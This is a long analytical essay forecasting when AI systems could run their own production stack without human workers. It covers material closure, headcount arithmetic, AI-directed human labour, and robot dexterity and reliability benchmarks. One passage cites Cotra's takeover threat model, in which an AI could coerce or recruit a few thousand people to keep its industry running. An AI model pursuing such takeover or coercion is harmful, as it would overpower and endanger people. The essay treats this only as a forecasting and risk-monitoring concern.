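Engineers who study self-reproducing machines call this the problem of closure. A system has complete closure if it can supply all the materials, parts and know-how needed to build and run a copy of itself.

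The theory began with the mathematician John von Neumann. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which is surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts and has a memory tape that holds instructions for what to build. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it matches the instructions, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together until it has a duplicate of itself, then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

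Von Neumann's machine uses the same tape in two ways. It follows the tape's instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it. This avoids the infinite regress that critics had thought made self-reproduction impossible, in which a machine must contain a description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann later worked out a mathematically rigorous version on a checkerboard whose squares can each be in one of 29 states. So there is no logical obstacle to machines that reproduce. But his machine is supplied with ready-made parts, and making parts is most of what an industrial economy does.

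NASA took on the harder version in a 1980 summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would use only local materials to grow into a system able to build complete copies of itself. To design one, engineers would list every part of the factory and check whether the factory could make it. For each part it couldn't make, they would add a machine that could, but that machine would have parts of its own, some of which the factory might not be able to make either.

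Whether this process ends depends on how many new kinds of part each addition brings in. If making each part requires, on average, more than one new kind of part, the list grows without limit. If the average is one half, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. The factory also has to make enough of each part, quickly enough.

The last few percent of the materials can be by far the hardest to supply. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. With 2 to 14 kilograms, it could supply more than 90% of the material it needed. To reach 100%, a simple factory made of 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms, while one that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000, because some of them are so rare on the Moon. These numbers don't apply to AI on Earth, where ores are richer, but an AI stack that used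 fewer materials and simpler parts would still be much easier to make self-sufficient. AI systems that had to survive alone might do better with cruder chips than today's best.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides closure into matter, energy and information. A system with information closure can control all of its own processes. A lunar factory that relied on operators on Earth would lack information closure, even if it could make all its own parts. An AI system that directed human workers would provide the control itself but depend on people to handle some of the matter.

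Earlier studies of space manufacturing, reviewed by Freitas and Merkle, concluded that 90 to 96% closure was attainable in particular cases. Engineers call the items a system can't make for itself "vitamin parts", by analogy with humans, who can reproduce but must get vitamin C from their food. Microchips usually top the list, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. This is no great problem for a Moon base, since chips are light and a rocket can deliver them. But AI systems run on chips, so chips are the part they would most need to make for themselves, even though most designers would choose to import them.

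Freitas and Merkle also report an argument that complete closure must be possible for matter and energy, because the factories of the United States together can evidently produce more factories. They reply to the objection that people run those factories by counting any system that builds all of its own structure as self-reproducing, whoever controls it. That definition is sensible for a theory of machines, but it leaves out whether the system needs people, which is the subject of the forecast. The American economy proves that the Earth has the necessary materials and that known processes can turn them into factories, but not that machines can do all the work.

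A system with 99% closure would still depend on whoever supplied the other 1%. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly complete closure the most critical issue for self-replication, since the factory has to make all its own components and all the tools for making them. A system needs 4% of its mass from outside at 96% closure and 1% at 99%. Higher closure therefore makes a given stock of vitamin parts, which the system can't make itself, last longer, but production still stops when the stock runs out.

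Growth makes a stockpile run out sooner. If AI systems had a ten-year supply of an essential component at the current rate of use, but their industry doubled every year, the supply would last only about three years. Cotra's definition requires indefinite growth, which no finite stock could support.

The argument applies only to parts and tasks that have no substitute. Machines might be able to do a human job, slowly or badly, even if they had never been used for it. Cotra expects AI systems ten years from now to handle unfamiliar tasks this way, by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error. A stack in which machines did 99% of the work could then survive losing its last workers, provided the machines learned the remaining 1% before anything vital broke down. An inventory of the stack should therefore record both how many people work at each stage and how long that stage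 could run without them.

### From tens of millions to thousands

Suppose the stack needs 30 million workers, and machines take over 99% of the work. It still needs 300,000 people. If output then grows tenfold while the human share stays at 1%, it needs 3 million, and after a hundredfold increase it needs all 30 million again. With *L* workers at the start, a share *a* of the work automated and output at *G* times its original level, the number of people is

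*L* × *G* × (1 − *a*)

| Share of the work automated | People needed at today's output | At 10 times the output | At 100 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9999% | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |

Each time output doubles, the human share of the work has to halve to keep the number of people constant. Reaching the few thousand people Cotra has in mind would take 99.99% automation at today's output, or 99.9999% if the stack had grown a hundredfold by then.

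Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach a more optimistic conclusion. If humans must still do one task in twenty, workers replaced by machines elsewhere can move to those tasks, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. He expects that by then someone will have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks. This is a good reason to think that they won't hold back growth for long. But AI can't be self-sufficient until they are automated, because an economy could grow twentyfold and still come to a halt if its workers died.

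Binder's argument also assumes that displaced workers can go where the remaining work is. Lee thinks that work will be scattered around the world. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. Lee considered a civilisation in which AI made all the decisions and people did only the necessary physical work. He first estimated that this would take tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident that thousands would be too few.

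Scattering the work across many sites could greatly increase the number of people needed. If the 30 million workers were spread over a million sites, with 30 at each, automating 99% of the work would leave three tenths of a job per site. If each site still needed one person on hand during working hours, the total would be a million people, more than three times the 300,000 that the simple calculation gives. Having someone there day and night would take about 4.2 million people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them. One technician could look after many sites if repairs could wait a few days, or if robots at the site could do most of them under remote control. Lee's objection is therefore strongest for work that is both urgent and hard to do remotely.

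Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining tasks, much as people in nearly automated factories still pick things up and put them down. If general-purpose robots learned most of the scattered tasks together, as she expects, the number of different sites would matter much less. Lee made a point in the debate that partly supports her. If AI needed only a thousand humanlike bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down once a week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. By this reasoning, a stack that needed only a few thousand people probably wouldn't need them for much longer, unless unreliable robots couldn't do their tasks at all.

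Cotra thinks a drop from a million to a thousand in the number of people AI depends on matters more than a drop from a thousand to none. An AI system trying to take over the world would struggle to keep a million unwilling people at work, but it might manage with a thousand by coercing some and recruiting willing helpers. She therefore wants to know well in advance when the number is approaching the thousands, even if full self-sufficiency is still years away.

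### The people behind the workers

In 2010, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain the present level of technology. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his estimate of between 100 million and a billion. The upper figure is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. He based the lower figure on the number of specialities in a modern economy. He thought civil aviation alone might require half a million people.

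Much of Stross's total consists of people who train other people. Even a field with only 500 specialists needs about 20 new ones every year, which requires teachers, and later replacements for the teachers. In the longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he also points out that the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain every important part of it with the tools and skills on board, which no airliner crew can do. The work of maintaining a complicated machine has moved to distant factories and offices, so counting only the people who work near the machine leaves it out.

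Other estimates are higher than Stross's minimum but within his range. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* starts with 400 million people in the United States, more than the country has, and adds 200 million for the people who produce its imports and their suppliers. It concludes that these 600 million could provide nearly everything a modern industrial society makes, along with a steady flow of new technology. Marginal Revolution guesses that a billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer than they are now if they were the only people in the world, partly because poor countries supply valuable raw materials. All these figures are rough guesses and cover whole populations, including children and pensioners, whereas Cotra's tens of millions are the people needed to sustain AI.

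AI could do without much of what Stross counted. It doesn't need passenger aircraft, and once one AI system has learned a speciality, copying it costs far less than training a person. Schools and universities, which make up a large part of his estimate, would matter only if the stack still needed some humans. A few hundred thousand remaining specialists would need food, housing, medicine and successors, and some of the people who provided these would need specialists of their own. The total might be several times the number who worked directly on AI, although automated farms and AI teachers could reduce it. Replacing the last workers could therefore remove the need for many more people than the workers themselves.

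### AI-directed human labour

The AI systems might not need specialists for long, however, if they could direct other people. Cotra suggested to Lee that unskilled workers could wear cameras and earpieces while an AI system guided them through tasks that now require trained staff. An AI population that depended on such workers would still need human labor, but not most human expertise.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automated factories because it requires advances in AI's cognitive abilities but not in robotics. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that such labour could raise physical output about tenfold. The version published on the forum LessWrong suggests that this could happen within a few years.

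The estimate multiplies three gains. Real-time advice could roughly double output per worker by bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best. Better planning could raise output by a factor of about three by doing the same for ordinary firms. People who lost their desk jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds down to about ten in what it calls a rough research note.

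The doubling of output per worker relies on an assumption about how much workers differ. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times the average output. If output follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces about 1.6 times the average. Another study suggests 1.9 times. A commenter on the LessWrong version passed on an objection from David Manheim, an AI risk and policy researcher, that real differences between workers are more likely to have a fat tail, with a few people many times better than the rest. If so, Forethought would have underestimated what AI direction could achieve. Benjamin Todd, who has written about differences in productivity, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution, except in elite knowledge work.

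Manheim's objection makes less difference if the best workers owe their lead to strength, steady hands or long practice, because advice through an earpiece can pass on their decisions but not their physical abilities. The estimate's more serious weakness, in the other direction, is that workers need machines, materials and power as well as advice. Binder modelled an investment boom after the arrival of AGI, with robots as well as human workers, and found that electricity generation would quadruple in about six years, with the first doubling taking about four. His model keeps the production methods of 2017, so it leaves out the gains from better management that Forethought counts on. Even so, a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years would require AI to find enormous savings in energy and equipment. A smaller gain seems more likely at first.

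AI-directed labour could also make the count of workers misleading for a while. On Forethought's figures, each worker would produce about six times as much, so a stack of 30 million workers could maintain its present output with 5 million. But Forethought expects many people to move into physical work at this stage, because AI would have made their desk skills worthless. The number of people in the stack could rise for years while its dependence on any particular person fell. Someone tracking only the headcount would think AI was becoming less self-sufficient, so a useful inventory would count the expert workers separately.

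Lee puts this stage, in which AI directs human workers, a decade or more before robots could replace them. His other forecasts are also consistent with a gap of several decades, because AI-directed labour needs little more than willing workers and the cognitive abilities that he thinks AI could have within ten years.

Running a small business is a modest test of whether AI can already manage this kind of work. A shop needs no rare expertise, and people can do the lifting, so an AI system that fails to run one is failing at management. One such test was the vending machine that Cotra thought Claude Opus 4.5 could not run at a profit. In January 2026 she thought AI agents did worse than people on long, open-ended projects because they were worse at learning on the job and remembering things over long periods. In August, Binder still compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child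 run a lemonade stand. An AI system that writes excellent software may still run a shop badly, and managing a mine or a chip factory would require the same memory and judgement for much longer, with far more expensive mistakes.

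## Judging whether robots have the skill

Every stage of the AI production stack needs repairs, and most repairs require hands. Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of the robots do anything like this work. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asked whether humanoids are of so little use because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". If the control software is at fault, one good AI model could make robots useful soon after its release, including existing ones, but if the body is at fault, even a brilliant AI system would need someone to make better hands first.

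Cotra mainly blames the software but allows that robot thumbs may be too clumsy or that robot hands may feel too little. Lee argues that robot bodies fall short of human ones, starting with the hand. Human hands are full of touch sensors, move very precisely and can bend in many ways, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. He also thinks robots balance less well than people, and that matching the human body might even take a different kind of technology. He says engineers can build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but are nowhere near building one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

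Lee understands that dancing is fairly easy for robots while gripping is hard. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, which Erdil used in his argument about computing power. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at board games and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child. He argued that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and that natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that people use them without thinking. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard even when it takes little computation. The paradox helps explain why software beat people at chess long before robots could clear a table. But it can't settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee, because evolution improved hands along with the brains that control them.

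### How robots learn to move

The first robots to use large language models left the movements to other software. Google's SayCan, from April 2022, could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and driving to the spill, but separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into motion. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how, a year later, Google's researchers took a model that handled both text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could control the movements itself. The result, RT-2, turned a camera image and an instruction into numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model, and many specialised control models now work in much the same way.

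The largest version of RT-2 could give only one to three commands a second. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model uses a separate module to produce continuous movement and needs 73 milliseconds to plan one second of motion.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a later model from the same company. A vision-language model with about four billion parameters takes in recent images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". A smaller network, the action expert, then produces a short stretch of movement. The robot carries it out, takes new images, and the cycle repeats. In training, engineers adjust the network π to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. They maximise the average, over all the recordings, of

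log π(*a* | *o*, *c*)

Here *o* stands for what the cameras and joint sensors recorded up to a given moment, *c* for the instruction and other context, and *a* for the movements that came next.

Many of the recordings are made while a person steers the robot through a task by remote control. Others are videos of people or records of the robot's own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the software tries a task many times, often in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to favour actions that score well.

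A model that imitates all its data will imitate the bad attempts too, or blend several good methods into one that doesn't work. To prevent this, Physical Intelligence labels each attempt with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. The model learns what both clumsy and good attempts look like, and the operator then asks for a fast attempt with a score of 5. A second model can also generate an image of what the cameras should see a moment later, such as the gripper closed around a fridge handle. The image conveys details that the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out.

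With this training, π0.7 followed instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. It ran an espresso machine about as well as models trained on that one task by reinforcement learning. It also folded T-shirts with a robot that had no laundry examples in the training data. People could coach it aloud through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and then use the coaching to train a planner that did the task without their help.

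These are the company's own tests, and an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, did much less well on RoboLab-120, a public benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, each described in ordinary language. It succeeded in 28.0% of 1,200 attempts, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). π0.7 may well do better, and a model trained on real scenes may do worse in simulation. Still, the gap suggests that a control model's skill on tasks its makers chose to show is a poor guide to its skill on tasks chosen by others.

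Other companies report progress with unfamiliar situations. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild each demonstrated a model that could copy a task after seeing a person do it once. When told to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, Generalist's GEN-1.5 removed the paper first, although nobody had mentioned it. Cotra has said that this kind of progress is a test of her forecast. If the technology stagnated for a couple of years after Google DeepMind's 2025 videos of robots coping with slight disturbances, she said, she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later, at least by way of robots.

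### The shortage of training data

Language models learned from internet text, but the internet has no comparable record of how robots should move. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a Berkeley thesis supervised by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, concludes that robots do not yet benefit from scale as language models do, because robot data is expensive. If each of the 130,000 demonstrations used to train the robot model RT-2 lasted twenty seconds, the whole set came to about 720 hours, or a month of continuous recording. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2020 partly because such data was scarce.

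Simulation is the cheapest way to get more training data. A virtual robot can repeat a movement thousands of times in seconds, and nothing breaks when it falls. But the training can fail when the real world differs from the virtual one. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot trained in simulation performs like a gymnast going through a practised routine blindfolded, and it crashes when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. According to the Hindustan Times, this is why the sprints and high jumps at Beijing's robot games are poor evidence of general ability. It also fits what Lee has heard about dancing. A dance depends mostly on the robot's own weight and motors, which engineers can measure and simulate, whereas a grip depends on how soft, slippery or heavy an unfamiliar object is.

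Programmers can add virtual kerbs to a simulation, but they can't anticipate everything a robot might encounter. Several companies therefore use world models, AI systems that generate an interactive video of a whole scene. The driverless-car companies Waymo and Wayve already train their software this way. World models have gaps too. They work poorly in situations missing from their own training data, and somebody has to go out and record those situations.

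Some firms now do this on an industrial scale. In 2024 AgiBot opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. American start-ups pay people to wear sensors while they work. But AgiBot's William Shi expects the robots that customers buy to be the best source of data in the long run. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording for ten hours a day, would collect 100,000 hours daily, more than a hundred times RT-2's whole dataset on the same assumption. But customers want robots that already have the skill. According to the research firm Counterpoint, over 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Remote operation could solve this problem, because a person can take over whenever the software fails, and the robot earns money while it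 gathers data.

AI agents can also supervise the practice. In June 2026, researchers at Nvidia described a system in which coding agents ran a small robot laboratory by themselves. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* explains that the agents reset the task after each attempt, checked whether it had worked, studied the logs and rewrote the training code, while several robots practised in parallel. People still install GPUs in data centres, so the experiment is directly relevant to the AI production stack. It also suggests that robots may come to need much less human time per skill, even if they need just as much practice.

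### General models at the controls

Until the summer of 2026, general-purpose AI models were bad at moving robots directly. In July, Anthropic published tests in which models controlled arms, four-legged robots and humanoids at several levels, from setting the force of each motor to giving broad instructions to a separate controller. The models could write useful control programs. But when the best of them chose the movements itself, it succeeded only 5.5% of the time on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm, compared with 86% for a specialised model.

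OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. Nobody had designed it for robots, but it can use camera images to choose where a gripper should go next, while conventional software calculates how to bend the joints. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150, using a camera to check its progress. In a test by the independent evaluator Robocurve, Anthropic's Fable 5 put a block in a bowl in 5% of attempts, compared with 95% for Astra.

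Larger tests followed. Nvidia's researchers ran Astra on RoboLab-120, and unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports the results. In November, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine general models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, came first.

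| Task | Robot | Controller | Successes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a red block in a bowl | Arm | Astra | 19 of 20 | Huxiu |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | Arm | Astra | 2 of 20 | Huxiu |
| Stand three bottles upright | Arms | Astra, original controls | 5 of 10 | Laurente-Ticong |
| Stand three bottles upright | Arms | Astra, modified controls | 10 of 10 | Laurente-Ticong |
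| RoboLab-120 | Simulated | Astra, choosing the movements itself | 66.3% | unwire.hk |
| RoboLab-120 | Simulated | Best specialised model | 51.0% | unwire.hk |
| Put dishes in a dishwasher rack | Simulated humanoid | Nine general models | 5 dishes in 90 trials | Laurente-Ticong |
| Put laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid | Nine general models | None | Laurente-Ticong |

A block can land anywhere in a bowl, but a puzzle piece has to line up with its slot and then slide in under slight pressure. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the difference between 19 and 2 is much too large to be luck. RoboLab-120 mostly tests whether a robot recognises the right object, understands relations between objects and does things in the right order. General models are good at these things, so Astra's lead there is little evidence of dexterity.

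Tests with jointed hands support the same conclusion. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot found that Astra struggled to coordinate the contacts of several fingers when moving an object within a robot's hand. With a specialised model to help with the movements, it succeeded in five of ten dexterous trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80%. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation as showing a good grasp of meaning but limited precise control.

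In the Artificial Analysis test, all nine models could steer the humanoid around a warehouse without touching the packages. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers around it. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a dish and told the models it was fragile. Seven of the nine broke it at least once.

Scores also depend heavily on how engineers connect a model to a robot. In the bottle test, the success rate doubled when Robocurve kept the same arms and model but let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. On RoboLab-120, Astra's score ranges from 57.1% to 74.8% depending on the set-up and the computing budget. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study that found the same for Claude models. Published scores therefore probably understate what current models can do with current robots. Not all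 general models share Astra's ability, as *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) warns after ranking Astra against every specialised model on another public benchmark.

In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, explaining that general models had proved directly useful for robots. The company was also under pressure to cut costs, which makes the decision weaker evidence of that usefulness. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move to mean that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem, but he still thinks robots will need small models that run on board. Astra often needs many seconds of processing between movements, far too long for most real work.

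The important fact for the debate between Cotra and Lee is that a model with no special robot training could do these tasks at all. In 2020, OpenAI thought robots needed data that nobody had. Six years later, a model trained mainly for other purposes outscored the specialists on a test of understanding and sequence. The shortage of robot data now looks less serious for deciding what to do and where to move, though it is still a serious problem once the robot's fingers touch something.

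### Brooks's argument about touch

Lee suspects that some of his ideas about robot hands come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were training their robots on the wrong data and that more of it would not help.

His argument starts from machine learning's success at recognising speech, labelling images and producing language. In each case, he says, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that suits human senses or human language. Speech software splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Image software keeps track of which pixels are neighbours and looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, a design that goes back to studies of the brains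 of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common fragments. Touch has no such tradition, because nobody has developed standard ways to record, store, transmit and replay it.

Human hands depend heavily on touch. Brooks cites a figure of about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. There are four kinds, and some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Yet he says Tesla and the robot maker Figure planned to train their humanoids mainly on video of people doing tasks, which shows the fingers' movements but not how hard they press.

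Brooks illustrates the point with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

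The experiment also supports a weaker conclusion, because the woman did light the match. She had learned the skill with normal feeling in her fingertips and had no time to practise without it, so someone who had never had that feeling might do better. A machine with little sense of touch might therefore be able to do many jobs slowly and clumsily. That could be enough for self-sufficient AI, which need not be fast. But the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and arm, which is more than most robots can do.

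A commenter on the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires. He added that people without touch can't reach into a bag they can't see into and pick out the right object from several by feel.

Another objection is that machines could substitute other senses. In the debate, Clara Collier compared this to driverless cars, where lidar and radar make up for what a camera misses. A robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared. A commenter on Brooks's essay also suggested ultrasound, temperature and motion sensors. Brooks replied that he didn't object to such solutions and denied only that ordinary cameras would be enough. If this much narrower claim is right, companies that train on video alone will fail, but a company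 that measures force and contact might succeed.

Brooks's opponents can also point to language models. Many researchers, including Brooks, once expected that a machine would need some experience of the world to use language well, and they were wrong. Perhaps enough video could make up for missing touch data, as enough text made up for missing experience. But language models could learn from text across the internet, and no dataset of that size exists for manual skills.

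Simple tools have done well, too. Most factory robots still grip with suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks reports that nobody has made hands with jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, yet factories have used robots productively for sixty years. The robots that learned to install GPUs in Nvidia's experiment had nothing like a human's sense of touch either. To show how far robots had to go, Brooks had also pointed to a list of fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, including opening a door with a round knob and hanging up a dress shirt. Holson had thought home robots were fifteen years away, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat his test within months.

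Where a simple gripper can't handle an object, people sometimes change the object. Brooks notes that parcel companies have adopted soft packaging that suction cups can lift more easily. Lee similarly conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Brooks mainly disputes the claim that humanoids will take over human jobs without any such changes. An AI-run industry could make any of these changes, but it would have to make them before it lost its human workers or have robots good enough to do the rebuilding.

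Brooks's worries about the safety of walking robots matter even less for self-sufficient AI. Today's humanoids balance by pumping energy through stiff legs, and he advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized one. A robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much energy, so the apparent safety of small models is little evidence that large ones are safe. This danger could keep humanoids out of workplaces for years. But if machines were running an industry after every human had died, there would be no people for them to injure, and they could use wheels on factory floors.

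### Letting a person control the robot

Letting a skilled person control the robot is a direct way to test its body separately from its software. If the person can do a job through the robot, the body must be good enough for that job, and any failure under AI control comes from the software. If the person can't, better AI may not help.

Robot bodies are often more capable than their reputation suggests. Every successful demonstration that a company records by remote operation shows that the robot's body can do that job. In Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding trial, expert operators had already folded shirts with the unfamiliar robot, and π0.7 matched their first attempts. The experts would presumably have improved with practice, so their first attempts are only a lower bound on what the body could do. In Anthropic's experiments with robot dogs, people learned after some practice to nudge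 a beach ball gently back to its base, so the dogs' bodies were capable of the task, but Claude struggled with it.

Changing a robot's software while keeping its body the same gives similar evidence. A robot that puts a block in a bowl 95% of the time with Astra and 5% of the time with an earlier model did not need a better gripper for that job. For picking things up, carrying them and folding cloth, the evidence from 2026 favours Cotra's view.

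Failures are harder to interpret, because the operator may lack information that a different link to the robot would provide. Holson says that operators currently get no sense of force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and feel nothing through them. Holson also guesses from videos that the movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres. An operator can handle a towel despite these limits, but not a small screw. So when an operator fails, the fault may lie with the robot's hand, the sensors in it, or a headset that can't pass on what the sensors measure. An AI system could read those sensors directly and might succeed where the person failed.

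Better equipment can distinguish between these explanations. Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fixed a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's. The wearer feels some of the forces on the joints, and sensors in the robot's fingers record the contact. If people could do delicate repairs with such a device but not with a headset, that would show the robot hand is adequate, and the recordings would be the kind of data Brooks says is missing.

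The labour market offers a rougher test. A person in a low-wage country who controls a robot over the internet has all the intelligence the job could need. If current robot bodies could do most manual work, companies should be hiring many such operators. Some use them to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles, but there is little sign of a boom, even though a humanoid from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. This favours Lee, though not decisively, since frequent breakdowns, slow work or a clumsy headset would also deter buyers.

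The most helpful comparison would take a long list of real maintenance jobs and score a person using their own hands, a person operating a robot and an AI system controlling the same robot, but nobody has published one. Fitting the puzzle piece would be a good first test. If a practised operator could fit it 18 times in 20 with the arm that Astra used, Astra's 2 in 20 would reflect a software problem that a later model might solve within a year or two.

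The Hindustan Times says the best robot hands now match or exceed human hands in dexterity, though Brooks would rate them lower. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says robot hands can't match human hands for sensitivity. People can find a single grain of sand by touch or notice that one object is slightly warmer than another. Giving robots this ability would take new sensors and new software to interpret their readings. The lack of sensitivity would probably matter most in repairs, because a technician often has to reach behind a panel, where no camera has a clear view, and feel whether a connector is loose.

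## Judging whether robots are reliable and cheap enough

A robot that has once found a loose connector behind a panel has the skill for the job. To be useful in a power station, it has to do such jobs repeatedly for years without someone standing by to help. The Hindustan Times points out that this is much harder than doing a job once, and it is harder still in a dusty factory or outdoors.

Whether a skilled robot is worth having depends on how often it succeeds, how fast it works, how long it runs before needing repair or human help, how long its battery lasts, how much work a repair takes and what the robot costs. Poor performance on one of these measures can outweigh good performance on several others. For example, a robot that never drops a part may still be impractical if it burns out a motor every week. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* warns that demonstrations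 show a robot at its best and not how consistently it works, so they rarely reveal how it scores on these measures.

### Factory trials

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses fifteen humanoid robots from the company Leju to load parts into its machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a November 2026 article by an author at the market-information firm CLS Marketwatch, reports that the robots handled more than 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

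A robot that succeeds 98% of the time fails once in every fifty attempts. If it takes 40 seconds a part, it fails about every 33 minutes, and fifteen such robots would have a failure about every two minutes. If a person needed one minute to fix each failure, this would take up almost half of their time. The factory might still save labour, because fifteen robots at this speed load as many parts as five or six workers. But someone has to be there all the time unless the robots can correct their own mistakes.

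The article also says the robots ran for around 1,000 hours. This seems to be the total for all fifteen robots, because if each had run that long, it would have loaded only one part every fifteen minutes. That is about 67 hours per robot, or less than two working weeks in a year. One skilled worker could have loaded all 60,000 parts in about 250 hours. City News Service says the robots' mean time between failures meets the required standard but doesn't say what the standard is, and 67 hours is far too short to show that a robot will last for years.

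Most of the effort at ZhaoFeng went into adapting the robots to the factory. When they arrived, they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil stains, people walking past and changes in the light then caused errors that had not occurred in the laboratory. According to the article's forecast, humanoids will need at least another eight years before they can do more technical work in car plants, such as welding, painting and assembling wiring.

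BMW's trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, was similar in scale. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 humanoids spent eleven months there placing sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. Figure's targets were to complete a three-part cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and get through each shift without human intervention. It has not published how close the robots came. In the Russian report *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*, Levi gives the targets for accuracy and interventions as if the robots had met them.

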